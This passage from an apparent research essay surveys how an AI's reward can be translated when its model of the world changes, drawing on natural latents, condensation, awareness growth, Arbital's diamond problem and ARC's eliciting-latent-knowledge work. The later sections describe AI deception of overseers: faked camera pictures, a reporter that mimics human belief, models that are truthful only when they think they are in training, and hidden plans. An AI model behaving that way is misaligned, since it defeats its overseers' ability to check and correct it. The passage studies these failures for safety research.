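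Close predictions do not guarantee that the translation is safe. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which a channel carries a million random bits. One agent is almost sure that the output copies the input, and another is almost sure that the two are independent. Each gives a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰ to the other's view, so their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the first agent, the whole million-bit message is approximately a natural latent. For the other, a variable with no content is approximately natural, with an error of less than a billionth of a bit.

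A reward that depends on the message would have no counterpart in that empty variable, yet about 50 correctly received bits would bring the doubtful agent to even odds. A different construction, which resamples each observable given the rest, gives more stable latent variables in this example, but its general error bound grows with the number of observables. Some readers questioned whether stability is desirable, since a short scientific abstract can rightly change how a researcher divides up a subject. Another suggestion was that a sensible agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis instead of blending them. That seems reasonable, but the designer would then need a translation for each hypothesis.

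Optimization causes further trouble because the error terms are averages over the situations that the models predict. If the translated reward is 1 instead of 0 in one situation out of every thousand, the average error rises by only 0.001. But if the agent can bring about that situation at will, and more easily than it can heat the room, it may stay there permanently, which would raise the average error to 1.

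If a policy makes no situation more than k times as likely as before, the average error grows by at most a factor of k. For the room with five looks per batch, the bound of 0.043 multiplied by k exceeds 1 once k reaches 24, and then it guarantees nothing. A capable agent could easily make some situations more than 24 times as likely.

### Valued things that leave few traces

Requiring redundancy excludes much of what people care about. The missing friend's happiness, for example, may affect nothing the AI observes. In the extreme case of the coin under a cup that nobody can lift, the redundancy error is a full bit, so the theorem allows an error of 2 bits for a variable that contains only one.

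Everyday objects can also fail the condition. In the discussion of an earlier essay, also called *Natural Latents*, a reader objected that no single atom of a dog is enough to identify it as part of a dog, and an author agreed that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts. Larger parts help, since either the front half or the back half of a dog is enough to identify the animal. A reward for the presence of a dog could then carry over to any model whose latent variables explain everything the two halves have in common.

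Some quantities have effects that are too coarse to reveal their exact values. Suppose a bathroom's temperature determines both whether the mirror fogs and whether a person has goose pimples, and that both change at the same threshold. Either sign reveals which side of the threshold the temperature is on, but not the exact temperature. A reward that depends only on the side of the threshold would carry over to another model, but one that depends on the exact temperature might not.

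Wentworth and Lorell originally used a weaker "stochastic" condition, which requires that once one knows either sign, the other adds no information about the variable. The exact temperature satisfies this condition. They conjectured that wherever a variable satisfies it, there is also a variable that each part of the observations determines, with a comparable error. Their 2025 proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, contained an invalid step that they could not repair, and they published a new proof in August 2026. A designer may therefore be able to find a coarser version of a concept that carries over to another model, but must decide whether it is close enough to what the reward was about.

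### Condensation

Natural latents describe one shared quantity at a time, but a model of the world has many that overlap. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with whole systems of concepts. Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) compares such a system to the notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. In the best system, the clerk fetches as little text as possible for every set of questions.

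Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, works through a small case. A fair coin selects animals or tools as the topic. Each of three words is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The topic contains one bit of information, and so does each choice of word. One could store the three words separately, store the topic once for all of them, or store the topic only for words 2 and 3. The table gives the number of bits that the clerk has to fetch:

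| Question about | Least possible | Words stored separately | Topic stored for all three | Topic stored for words 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Storing the topic for all three words achieves the minimum every time. Eisenstat calls this system a perfect condensation. With the other systems, the clerk sometimes has to fetch the topic more than once.

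Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, explain that when two perfect condensations describe the same variables, any concept in one, combined with all the broader concepts above it, determines the corresponding combination in the other. The broader concepts are those whose tags include all of the concept's tags and more. A reward defined on such a combination would therefore carry over, although Gillen and Chiang don't discuss rewards. The simplest case is a reward on the topic of the three words, since there is nothing above the topic.

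They also show that agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. The topic is an exact natural latent, because each word reveals it and the words are independent given the topic. Perfect condensation generally requires the same kind of redundancy, in that any one of the variables a concept helps to explain must be enough to determine the concept. Unlike natural latents, condensation can also include details that belong to only one variable, such as whether word 1 is "cat" or "dog".

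With natural latents, Bob can use any variable that mediates, however untidy, whereas the agreement theorem for perfect condensations requires both models to be well organized. If the AI learns its own model, a designer can't ensure this unless training rewards good organization. Both theories also assume that the agents already share some variables. In *Condensation & Relevance* (2026), Demski notes that these variables need not be directly observable, as long as the agents agree that they exist. A designer could therefore use quantities such as the temperature in each corner of a room, but would first have to find them in the new model.

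Eisenstat is now developing weaker conditions. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), he describes "almost perfect" condensation, in which one may need several variables to recover a concept. For example, each observation might be the sum of rolls of two biased dice, with each die contributing to many observations. One can then recover a die's bias from a large enough set of sums, but not from any single sum.

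If the concepts are also sufficiently distinct, the two models' concepts correspond one to one. Without that condition, each concept in one model is a function of a small group of concepts in the other. This would still be enough for a reward, which can depend on several variables.

Natural scenes may not satisfy even the weaker conditions. The shape of a tree and the position of one branch are separate concepts, but you may need to see the branch to know the shape of the tree. Demski adds that some sets of variables have no condensation that is close to perfect. Demski also says that the theory measures how much information must be fetched, but not how much computation is needed to use it.

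### Do separately trained networks learn the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell give informal evidence that minds in the same world form similar concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the possible meanings in mind. Engineers can also merge neural networks or graft parts of one onto another, which suggests that the networks represent information in similar ways.

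In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. A common test is to give two networks the same inputs and compare the lists of each input's nearest neighbors in their internal representations. If the lists have ten entries and share six on average, the score is 0.6. With 1,000 inputs, unrelated lists of that length would score about 0.01.

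Agreement on such neighbors has held up better than agreement on overall geometry. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, therefore favor the weaker hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the earlier comparisons changed the scale of the structure and the kind of property compared at the same time. Local agreement is useful for a reward but limited, because two networks might both place a lukewarm room near a warm one and still represent the difference between warm and cold in incompatible ways.

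Theoretical results support stronger agreement under special assumptions. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) shows that in a simple model closely related to deep linear networks, the usual training method aligns every layer of one network with every layer of another. The model also has solutions that make the same predictions without being aligned, but training doesn't find them, so the agreement comes from how the networks learn. The paper also cites earlier work that found no alignment between networks trained on unrelated data.

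*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about language models. If human-interpretable concepts generate the text, and the text is diverse enough, a model's representation is approximately

f(x) = A log p(c|x) + b,

where log p(c|x) lists the logarithms of the probabilities of the possible concept values c given the text x. The matrix A and the vector b depend on the model. If two models both satisfy this equation and their matrices are invertible, a linear map plus a constant translates one representation into the other. A reward that is linear in one representation would then be linear in the other as well. But someone would still have to find the map, for instance by learning it from labeled data.

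Other researchers are more cautious. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) concludes from the literature that models trained for similar tasks sometimes converge somewhat, though the extent is unclear. One proposed cause is that training favors simple representations, and another is that few representations can serve many tasks at once. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to, and that the inputs used to compare them also affect the result. Most of this work concerns images and text, whereas an agent needs to predict the effects of its actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) asks whether learning to predict those effects leads separate models to a common structure.

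Kirchner has tried to apply condensation directly to networks, comparing several ways of extracting concepts from a network's internal activity on 50,000 short passages per dataset. One was a sparse autoencoder, which describes each input with a few features out of a large set. On artificial data with seven known concepts, the autoencoder achieved 86% of the best possible improvement over storing the data raw. On the openings of children's stories, it also beat principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions of greatest variation.

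Principal component analysis did better than the autoencoder when the shared concept was a choice among 50 words, because the autoencoder split this choice into many features, such as "word 1 is gym". On random passages from the web, neither method found much. Kirchner did not test whether two good condensations agree, the result that would matter most for carrying over a reward. One could start by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they find the same concepts and connect them to the same words.

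## Preferences when new possibilities come into view

A new model may include possibilities that the old one left out, such as smoke in a room that the old model could only represent as warm or cold. Economists and philosophers have studied how rational agents should change their beliefs and preferences when this happens. Their work is mostly about people, and more about beliefs than values, but some of their results also apply to rewards.

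### Values for propositions

Most versions of decision theory start from a complete list of possible worlds and give each a utility. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that instead gives probabilities and values to propositions, such as "the room is warm". One can negate any proposition, or join any two with "and" or "or". The theory works even if no proposition settles every question, as a possible world would.

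The values must follow an averaging rule. If A and B can't both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose V(warm) = 1, and the agent begins to consider smoke. It thinks that 10% of warm rooms are smoky. If V(warm) stays at 1, the rule requires

0.9 × V(warm and clear) + 0.1 × V(warm and smoky) = 1.

Both new values could be 1, or they could be 2 for clear and −8 for smoky. The rule connects the new values without determining them, much as the old rewards didn't determine the reward for the foam box.

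V(warm) also depends on the agent's beliefs. If warm rooms are worth 2 without smoke and −8 with it, V(warm) falls to −3 when the agent learns that half of all warm rooms are smoky. A reward function with R(warm) = 1 gives 1 whatever the agent believes. A designer who reads an old reward as a Jeffrey-Bolker value must therefore decide whether the 1 applied to warmth itself or to warm rooms as they usually are.

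Demski uses Jeffrey-Bolker theory in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* to oppose a view he calls reductive utility. On that view, utility is a computable function of worlds, which are physical configurations of the universe. A utility function about people would then have to include a way of detecting people among the particles. In Jeffrey-Bolker theory, an agent can have beliefs and values about chairs as directly as about quarks, since it infers both from experience. When it learns about quarks, it can add propositions about them and keep the ones about chairs.

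Demski also objects to requiring that a program can compute a world's utility. Suppose an agent gets 10 for pushing a button on any day it likes, and −10 if it never does. A program that searches a world for the push will run forever if there is none, so it never returns the −10. But the agent needs only a probability that it will push the button. If it starts with probability 1/2 for "never", 1/4 for day 1, 1/8 for day 2 and so on, its expected utility is 0 at first and about −7.8 after three days without a push. Pushing is worth 10, so the agent pushes at once.

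Kosoy, reviewing *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, agreed that ontology is a real problem but considered Jeffrey-Bolker theory neither sufficient nor necessary to solve it. A solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their values, and then prove that the resulting agent behaves well. Infra-Bayesian physicalism addresses the problem without giving up utility functions. She also doubted that the probabilities are always computable. Suppose coin flips choose a random computer program, and the button is pushed on day n if the program halts after n steps. One can compute the probability that the button is pushed by any given day, but the probability that it is ever pushed is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute.

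Demski replied that people move fluidly between ontologies. An economist may value only individuals' satisfaction, while a hippie speaks of good and bad energy. Combining what the two care about takes philosophical work that may never end, so there may never be a final set of objects on which to define a utility function. Kosoy saw no reason why mathematics should settle such a case. She would treat people's preferences as changing over time and have an AI learn how they change. Demski conceded to another critic that his essay shows only that a plausibly more useful alternative exists.

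Kosoy's complaint that Jeffrey-Bolker theory is insufficient seems right when the goal is to derive a reward. The theory lets an agent hold values without a complete ontology, but when a new possibility such as smoke comes into view, someone still has to decide how bad it is.

### Adding a possibility and splitting one

Philosophers call it awareness growth when an agent starts to consider a possibility it hadn't considered before. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't cover this, because it only moves probability among possibilities the agent already considers. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes that the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. If an agent gives rain 0.6 and dry weather 0.4, then becomes aware of snow and gives it 0.2, rain drops to 0.48 and dry weather to 0.32, so rain is still 1.5 times as likely as dry weather.

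Snow is an added possibility. If the agent instead realizes that rain can be light or heavy, it splits an existing possibility. Rain keeps its 0.6, which the agent divides between light and heavy rain.

Karni and Vierø define a state as a list of what each available act would lead to. Two acts with two possible consequences each give four states. Discoveries change these as follows:

| Discovery | States | Probabilities | Utilities |
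|---|---|---|---|
| A third consequence | 9, including the old 4 | Old states keep their ratios; the total for new states is free | Old consequences keep theirs; the new one's is free |
| A third act | 8, two for each old state | Each pair keeps its old state's share; the division within the pair is free | All stay the same |

Suppose a walker values a dry walk at 1, a wet walk at 0 and staying home at 0.35. Before the walker thinks of snow, going out is worth 0.4, which is better than staying home. Afterwards, going out is worth 0.32 + 0.2u, where u is the value of a snowy walk. It is still better than staying home only if u is above 0.15, and the theory doesn't determine u.

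The old utilities stay the same because an axiom requires that the agent's ranking of lotteries over old consequences not depend on which other consequences it knows about. In *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) reports that his earlier experiment with Ma failed to reject this axiom. But the participants only learned of extra outcomes in some lotteries, and he cautions that a discovery that transforms a person's outlook might have a different effect.

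Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probabilities of new events, and argue that Bayesian theory likewise doesn't predict an agent's first beliefs. In both cases, one infers these probabilities from the agent's choices. This defense is fair for a theory of people, who can say whether they would enjoy a walk in the snow, but it doesn't help a procedure that has only the old reward to work from.

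The theory also doesn't cover cases where a consequence splits into several, which can happen in a new ontology. A new act divides the states more finely, but each finer state still leads to the same consequences as before, so the utilities of those consequences carry over. If "warm" is a consequence and the agent discovers that warm rooms can be clear or smoky, neither row of the table applies.

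Later versions relax other assumptions. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) let a discovery rule out old states as well as add new ones. Karni and Vierø (2016) consider agents who expect to discover consequences that they can't yet imagine, and who already assign a utility to them. A designer could copy this by choosing a default reward for anything the old ontology doesn't cover. A low default would make the agent cautious, but it would also give good discoveries a low reward.

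### Discoveries that change the old ratios

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism isn't a general requirement of rationality, because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. In one of their cases, someone sees their partner, who claimed to be working late, enter a friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, although the person was already aware of both possibilities.

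Splitting can have the same effect. A filmgoer who doesn't know what the local cinema is showing thinks a thriller and a comedy are equally likely. The filmgoer then realizes that foreign films differ in how difficult their language is. The cinema's owner is simple-minded and so probably chose a film with easy language, and the filmgoer associates easy language with thrillers. If easy language has probability 0.8, and thrillers make up 70% of easy films and 30% of difficult ones, the probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.62.

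Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, holds that these examples combine two steps, a discovery that leaves the ratios unchanged and then an ordinary inference that changes them. Suppose a bettor has carefully compared two horses and hears at the last minute that a third will run, but knows nothing about it. Bradley sees no reason to revise the comparison of the first two. Steele and Stefánsson had already rejected the two-step account because, they argued, nothing happens between the steps that would explain the second.

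They also consider a weaker rule, Awareness Rigidity, under which the new probabilities conditional on one of the old possibilities being true should equal the old probabilities. They reject this rule for splits, because the old possibilities still cover everything after a split and the rule would keep the probability of a thriller at 0.5. They leave open whether it holds when a possibility is added.

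The two-step dispute matters little to a designer, because both sides accept that the ratios may end up different. Values could change too. Learning that warm rooms can be smoky might change how much a designer prefers warm rooms to cold ones, even before anyone considers how to reward smoke. A procedure that always preserves the old rewards does not allow for such a change.

### Which new possibility is the old one?

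*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) gives two cases that have the same form but need different answers. In the first, a guest is staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord. The guest hears someone singing in the shower and thinks it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to the guest that there may be another tenant. In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and an onlooker believes that the tails side always shows a lion. The onlooker then learns that some coins show Stonehenge instead.

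If the new possibility gets 0.2 in each case, sensible probabilities would be:

| | Landlord or heads | Bob or lion | Other tenant or Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cases, before | 0.5 | 0.5 | not considered |
| Singer, after | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Coin, after | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The probabilities of the landlord and Bob keep the same ratio, so the probability of "a tenant" rises to 0.6. Preserving every ratio would force "Bob" and "a tenant" to remain equally likely, so the other tenant would have zero probability. In the coin case, heads and tails keep the same ratio, and only the lion loses probability. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on reverse Bayesianism can give the right answer in both cases.

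Her explanation is that people already have attitudes to possibilities they haven't consciously considered. For example, a guest on a first visit to a communal house would hardly be surprised to find another tenant, while an old friend who knows the flat well would be astonished. Bradley accepts the counterexample but not the explanation. He imagines being disposed to bet at even odds on any claim about an unfamiliar thing whose name begins with "q". That disposition would cover the claim that quetzals can fly but give him no reason to believe it. Similarly, if a reward program happens to return a number for a smoky room, the number needn't reflect any judgment about smoke.

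Bradley's solution, taken from Joe Roussos, is for the agent to choose first which new possibilities correspond to each old one. For example, "the tenant" can correspond to Bob alone or to both tenants. Once the agent has chosen, reverse Bayesianism no longer contradicts itself. Bradley admits that the theory still needs an account of how to choose. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) likewise separates revising the set of possibilities from extending beliefs to it, and argues that we need a theory of the revision before we can state a rule for the extension.

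In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson disputes the distinction between adding and splitting possibilities, arguing that agents only ever split them and that orthodox Bayesianism can therefore handle awareness growth. On this view, snow was always part of the possibility "some other weather". Steele and Stefánsson object that an agent can't say what such a catch-all contains, and doubt that it's well defined for the agent.

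Most of these results concern only probabilities. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's ends as given and say little about them. But rewards also require choosing a correspondence between the old and new ontologies. Suppose a household robot gets a reward of 1 when "the tenant has had breakfast", and its old ontology contains only Bob. When another tenant moves in, the old reward fits both "Bob has had breakfast" and "some tenant has had breakfast". De Blanc's φ and Kosoy's λ can record a choice between such readings, but preserving the old rewards doesn't determine which to choose.

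Mahtani's cases also give some reason to doubt de Blanc's requirement that a translation depend only on the structure of the two models. But de Blanc's models include actions and observations, which might distinguish a second tenant from a second kind of coin, so the cases aren't conclusive.

A result of Schipper's also applies to rewards. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in one set of probabilities and 10% confident in another. After a discovery, the first set has ten equally likely extensions and the second has only one. Each extension of the first set has a 9% probability and the extension of the second has 10%, so an agent that adopts the most probable extension abandons the set it trusted more. A designer who is unsure between two rewards would make the same mistake by choosing the most probable extension. Averaging over the extensions, as in one of Kosoy's suggestions, avoids this.

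### Values in the division into states

All these approaches treat the states as a neutral background for the reward. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024) that some of a person's values lie in how they divide up the possibilities. She imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" and not "spicy or mild?". The question affects what she eats, but a reward function based on her present convictions would leave out this way of dividing the options.

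Aronowitz accepts that, for some artificial agents, a division into states only reflects the rewards behind it. A designer building a robot to find its way through hedge mazes can fix the reward first and then choose the simplest map that still leads to good plans. A robot that trims hedges needs a map that shows their heights, while one that walks between them needs only a floor plan. An observer could guess each robot's task from its map, but the map adds nothing to the reward.

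She argues that in people the divisions also have other sources. Gerwien and von Stutterheim (2018) asked French and German speakers to watch videos and press a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when a moving figure changed direction, where French tends to use a new verb. This is good evidence that present rewards don't fully determine how people divide up what they see, but weaker evidence that the divisions are values, since people can notice a turn without caring about it. Aronowitz knows of no study that tests whether old values survive in this way, and supports Masha's case with general findings that memories are slow to update.

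Her argument applies only to agents with limited computing power. In Jeffrey's theory, an ideal agent gives an act the same value however it divides up the possibilities. But the people who write reward functions aren't ideal agents, so the argument affects what they can convey by writing one.

In Aronowitz's example, Hamza always chooses the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single and double panes, and picks double because they are slightly safer for birds. He knows that a visible coating matters much more, but he doesn't divide the windows that way. An agent given Hamza's reward function and a more detailed model would buy coated windows, but if it were also given his way of dividing up the options, it would buy the same windows he did. Carrying over the reward alone treats his division as a mistake. Aronowitz thinks Hamza is ambivalent about birds and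 could become consistent by changing either his division or his explicit values.

A designer's ontology can be ambiguous in the same way. If it contains only "warm" and "cold", the designer may not care about smoke or may never have thought of it, and the reward function is the same in both cases. The designer may also have distinguished two states and given them equal rewards, as Masha might with meat and dairy. De Blanc's procedure produces only a number for each new state, so the distinction between those two states is lost. Kosoy's hidden rewards preserve it, because each new state still maps to one of the designer's original states.

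## Learning the translation from examples and human feedback

An agent can't tell from a reward defined on "warm" and "cold" what the designer thinks about smoke. But the designer could show the agent examples, answer its questions or rate what it does, and the agent could use this evidence to work out what the reward refers to in its own model. However, people can give reliable evidence only about situations they understand.

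### Finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, asks how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. Diamond has a precise definition (carbon atoms that each bond with four others), and the article allows the agent unlimited computing power. Even so, carbon may consist of something physicists haven't discovered, and the agent may represent it in a form nobody recognizes.

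AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and there is no general rule for finding diamonds inside them. AIXI could also fake pictures of diamonds, much as an agent could rewire the light in the room.

The designer could instead allow only hypotheses that describe universes of classical atoms. A program can then calculate the amount of diamond in any future the agent considers. But our universe isn't made of classical atoms, so the simplest allowed hypothesis that fits quantum experiments is that a giant computer, built from classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent would try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer, and its behavior in ours would be hard to predict. This is an example of the agent Christiano describes, which can never abandon its ontology and whose goal no longer corresponds to reality.

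People would want the agent to conclude that carbon atoms are really nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and to count those. Arbital calls this "utility rebinding" and knows of no candidate formula for it. It considers several partial methods, each with a difficulty:

- **An inspectable language.** The designer restricts hypotheses to a form such as a network of causes and effects, hoping that "diamond" will appear among the categories of the best one. But that network might simulate some other program that simulates the world, and then its categories would contain nothing familiar.
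- **A structural description.** The agent searches its model for things that consist of three kinds of smaller parts, six of each, and that bond with four others like themselves in a tetrahedron. It repeats the search whenever the model changes. Someone must understand the model's language well enough to guess how carbon would look in it.
- **Labeled pictures.** The designer defines diamonds as the causes of certain pictures. If the agent can model distant superintelligences, one of them could simulate many copies of the agent and show them the same pictures. The most probable cause would then be whatever that superintelligence chose.
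- **Questions to the programmers.** The agent asks when several matches fit. Arbital prefers this to averaging over the matches, which is how Kosoy's simplicity prior would treat rival extensions. But the agent first has to find the programmers in its new model, and it may have learned that programmers consist of classical carbon atoms.

A realistic agent would also use several levels of description, such as wings when it studies lift and atoms when it studies metal. According to Arbital, there is no known way to assign probabilities to such models, even with unlimited computing power. Arbital also predicts that this kind of agent would face the problem long before discovering new physics, when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

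Even a successful match leaves borderline cases. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as carbon-12 but has two more neutrons, counts as carbon. A designer who had never heard of isotopes wouldn't have given the agent an answer.

A commenter on the article thought the difficulty came from the choice of example. Because "diamond" has a crisp definition, designers are tempted to write the goal directly in the terms of one model, which nobody would try with more complicated values. In the commenter's view, an agent that learned the word from its perceptions could repeat the same learning process under a new physical theory. Whether this works depends on which meaning the agent learns.

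### Honest answers and believable answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how such learning could go wrong. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A part of the AI called the predictor takes a camera's video and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve plans whose predicted videos look good, so they might approve a plan that puts a fake picture in front of the camera. The predictor must represent the trick somewhere, or it couldn't predict the picture.

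The researchers therefore want to train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They think honest answers to such narrow questions might be enough to define an acceptable utility function. The training data come from simple situations in which people are sure of the answer. At least two reporters fit these data:

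- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human terms. If the predictor has a variable for the contents of each point in space, the translator looks through the points to find the diamond.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan.

People's beliefs are true in all the training cases, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. If some of those beliefs were mistaken, the human simulator would fit better because it would reproduce the mistakes. The reporters give different answers when the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it. Agreement with the original cases, the first of the five tests for a derived reward, therefore can't distinguish the reporter designers want from one that rewards deception.

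Since the answers don't distinguish the reporters, Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty on how a reporter computes them. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest that the researchers' organization held, adds the last row of this table:

| What to penalize | Why it might favor the translator | How the simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The translator needs only the links between two models, not the whole human model | The human model has a fixed size, but the links get longer as the predictor grows |
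| Computation time | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Working out human beliefs may be easy in the training cases |
| Waiting for the predictor's later results | The translator doesn't need the finished video | The simulator can stop once it knows what people will believe |
| Answers that vary little | Hidden facts vary even when the video doesn't | The simulator can use the predictor's state to choose at random among worlds that fit the video |

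The third row is the least obvious. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, whether or not the robber takes it. A reporter can finish early by answering "yes" at that point. Christiano and colleagues thought penalizing computation time was the most promising approach, since well-chosen training cases might make simulating a person slow enough for the penalty to work.

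In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", Christiano, Cotra and Xu used "ontology identification" for the part of the problem in which the predictor and the person both reason with probabilistic models and the reporter has to find the correspondence between the two models. They couldn't say whether this part made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. They considered a deep change in physics a useful but unlikely example, and worried more about an AI whose concepts are so messy that people wouldn't recognize them as concepts.

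These are worst-case arguments. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that the organization could describe a way each strategy it had considered could fail, but that these failures may or may not occur in practice.

### From answers to explanations

The Alignment Research Center later tried to avoid translation altogether. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using cases without tampering to find the normal reason why the predicted video shows a diamond, then testing whether that reason still applies in each new case. If it doesn't, an agent could withhold the reward without knowing what "diamond" means to a person. But something new and harmless could also change the reason. If the owner moved the diamond into a new glass box, for example, the agent might treat this as tampering.

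ARC's work now centers on explaining how trained networks produce their behavior. Christiano, who returned as its executive director in 2026, sets out the plan in *Returning to ARC*. Researchers would use these explanations to predict a network's behavior in new situations, then train against those predictions. An explanation might show, for example, that a model gives true answers only when it classifies its situation as training.

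The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that all such behavior has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior by training, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to watch a network during training, detect each new piece of structure, and use it to improve an estimate of the network's behavior. Researchers would derive this estimate from the network's workings instead of from samples.

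A critic in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubts that such a method would explain the right things. A hidden plan may have no effect on a model's performance in training, so the method must explain the plan without also explaining everything else that has no effect. ARC replied in 2026 that it had much clearer answers to most of these questions than in 2025. The problem from 2021 remains open, and by Christiano's odds it may stay open.

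### Could a concept extend itself?

Suppose someone did find a training method with a guarantee. The guarantee might have two parts, which sound modest. The reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes". It also answers "yes" to at least one case outside the set that people labeled. One argument holds that no method could keep both promises:

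1. People label a set of easy cases without error, and the method trains a reporter on them.
2. The reporter answers "yes" to some case outside the set. By the first promise, this answer is true.
3. The new case can therefore join the labeled ones, since its label is just as reliable.
4. The method trains another predictor and reporter on the larger set, perhaps with different sensors, and gets at least one more case.
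5. If a suitable predictor always exists, the process can come to rest only when it has settled every case.

A "suitable" predictor is one whose internal calculations contain enough information for a simple program to answer a further case correctly.

This conclusion seems too good to be true. Suppose a surgical robot has been trained on ordinary dogs to apply the word "healthy", and it evaluates a plan that would turn a dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog's organs would work, but it would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. Moving or rotating the dog would be harmless, and so would mirroring a diamond. To distinguish the changes that matter, the robot would need information about what people value in dogs and in diamonds, but its labels only answer factual questions. A method that stopped before the doubtful cases would need the same information to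 recognize where they begin. The argument, which nobody has turned into a formal proof, is that no method could get this information from a finite set of labels drawn from a narrow range, so no method can provide both guarantees.

Critics have challenged several steps, objecting for one that the process could go on forever without covering much. For example, a reporter might learn to recognize Hungarian essays about astrology from essays of up to 100,000 characters. It could then accept longer essays that end with one blank space, then those that end with two, and so on. Each round would add new cases, but the reporter would never judge an ordinary long essay. A guarantee that each round settles a fixed share of the remaining cases would rule out this example, but it's a much stronger guarantee.

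The labels also can't stay perfectly reliable. If each round has an independent 1% chance of producing a false "yes", the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one is 37%. Defenders of the argument suggested accepting a case only when several reporters with different sensors agree. This helps less than it seems to, because reporters that learn from the same cases may make the same mistakes.

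Other critics objected that repetition can't create information, since the original labels already determine how confident one should be about every case. The defenders agreed, but pointed out that each round could be a step in working out what the labels imply. They consider it an open question how much a narrow set of labels implies.

One critic suggested leaving out the repetition. The critic argued that two meanings of a word can agree on all the labeled cases and disagree on a new one, so a safe method must never answer "yes" there. The defenders replied that this reasoning would also rule out ordinary statistical learning, since photographs labeled "cat" and "dog" always fit some other distinction too, yet classifiers usually learn the intended one. The reply is fair, but an ordinary classifier only has to be right most of the time, on photographs like the ones it learned from, while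 the guarantee requires that a method never give a false "yes", even on new kinds of cases.

I find one further reply more persuasive than the argument itself.

A question needn't have an answer in every case. If the process only has to cover cases where "Is the diamond in the room?" has a clear answer, it would be less surprising if it settled them all. In the other cases, a reporter could answer "unclear", and an agent could avoid plans that lead to them. This would give up the requirement that the reward have a value in every state of every model. The agent would still have to recognize unclear cases, and these can look ordinary, as the mirrored dog example shows.

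### Inferring a reward from mistaken feedback

People can also rate what an AI does, but their ratings may rest on false beliefs. In an early experiment, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and they sometimes gave good ratings when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to treat each rating as a judgment of what the evaluator believed was happening. If someone praises the hand because it seems to hold the ball, the AI should learn that holding the ball is good.

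In their setup, a trajectory ξ is a sequence of states and actions. The list λ(ξ) gives the strength of each feature the person cares about, such as "the hand holds the ball", and the list R gives the reward for each feature. (Lang and Forré call the map λ the person's ontology.) The value of the trajectory is the weighted sum

G(ξ) = λ(ξ) · R.

The person sees only an observation o and believes that the features have strengths ε(o). The rating is therefore

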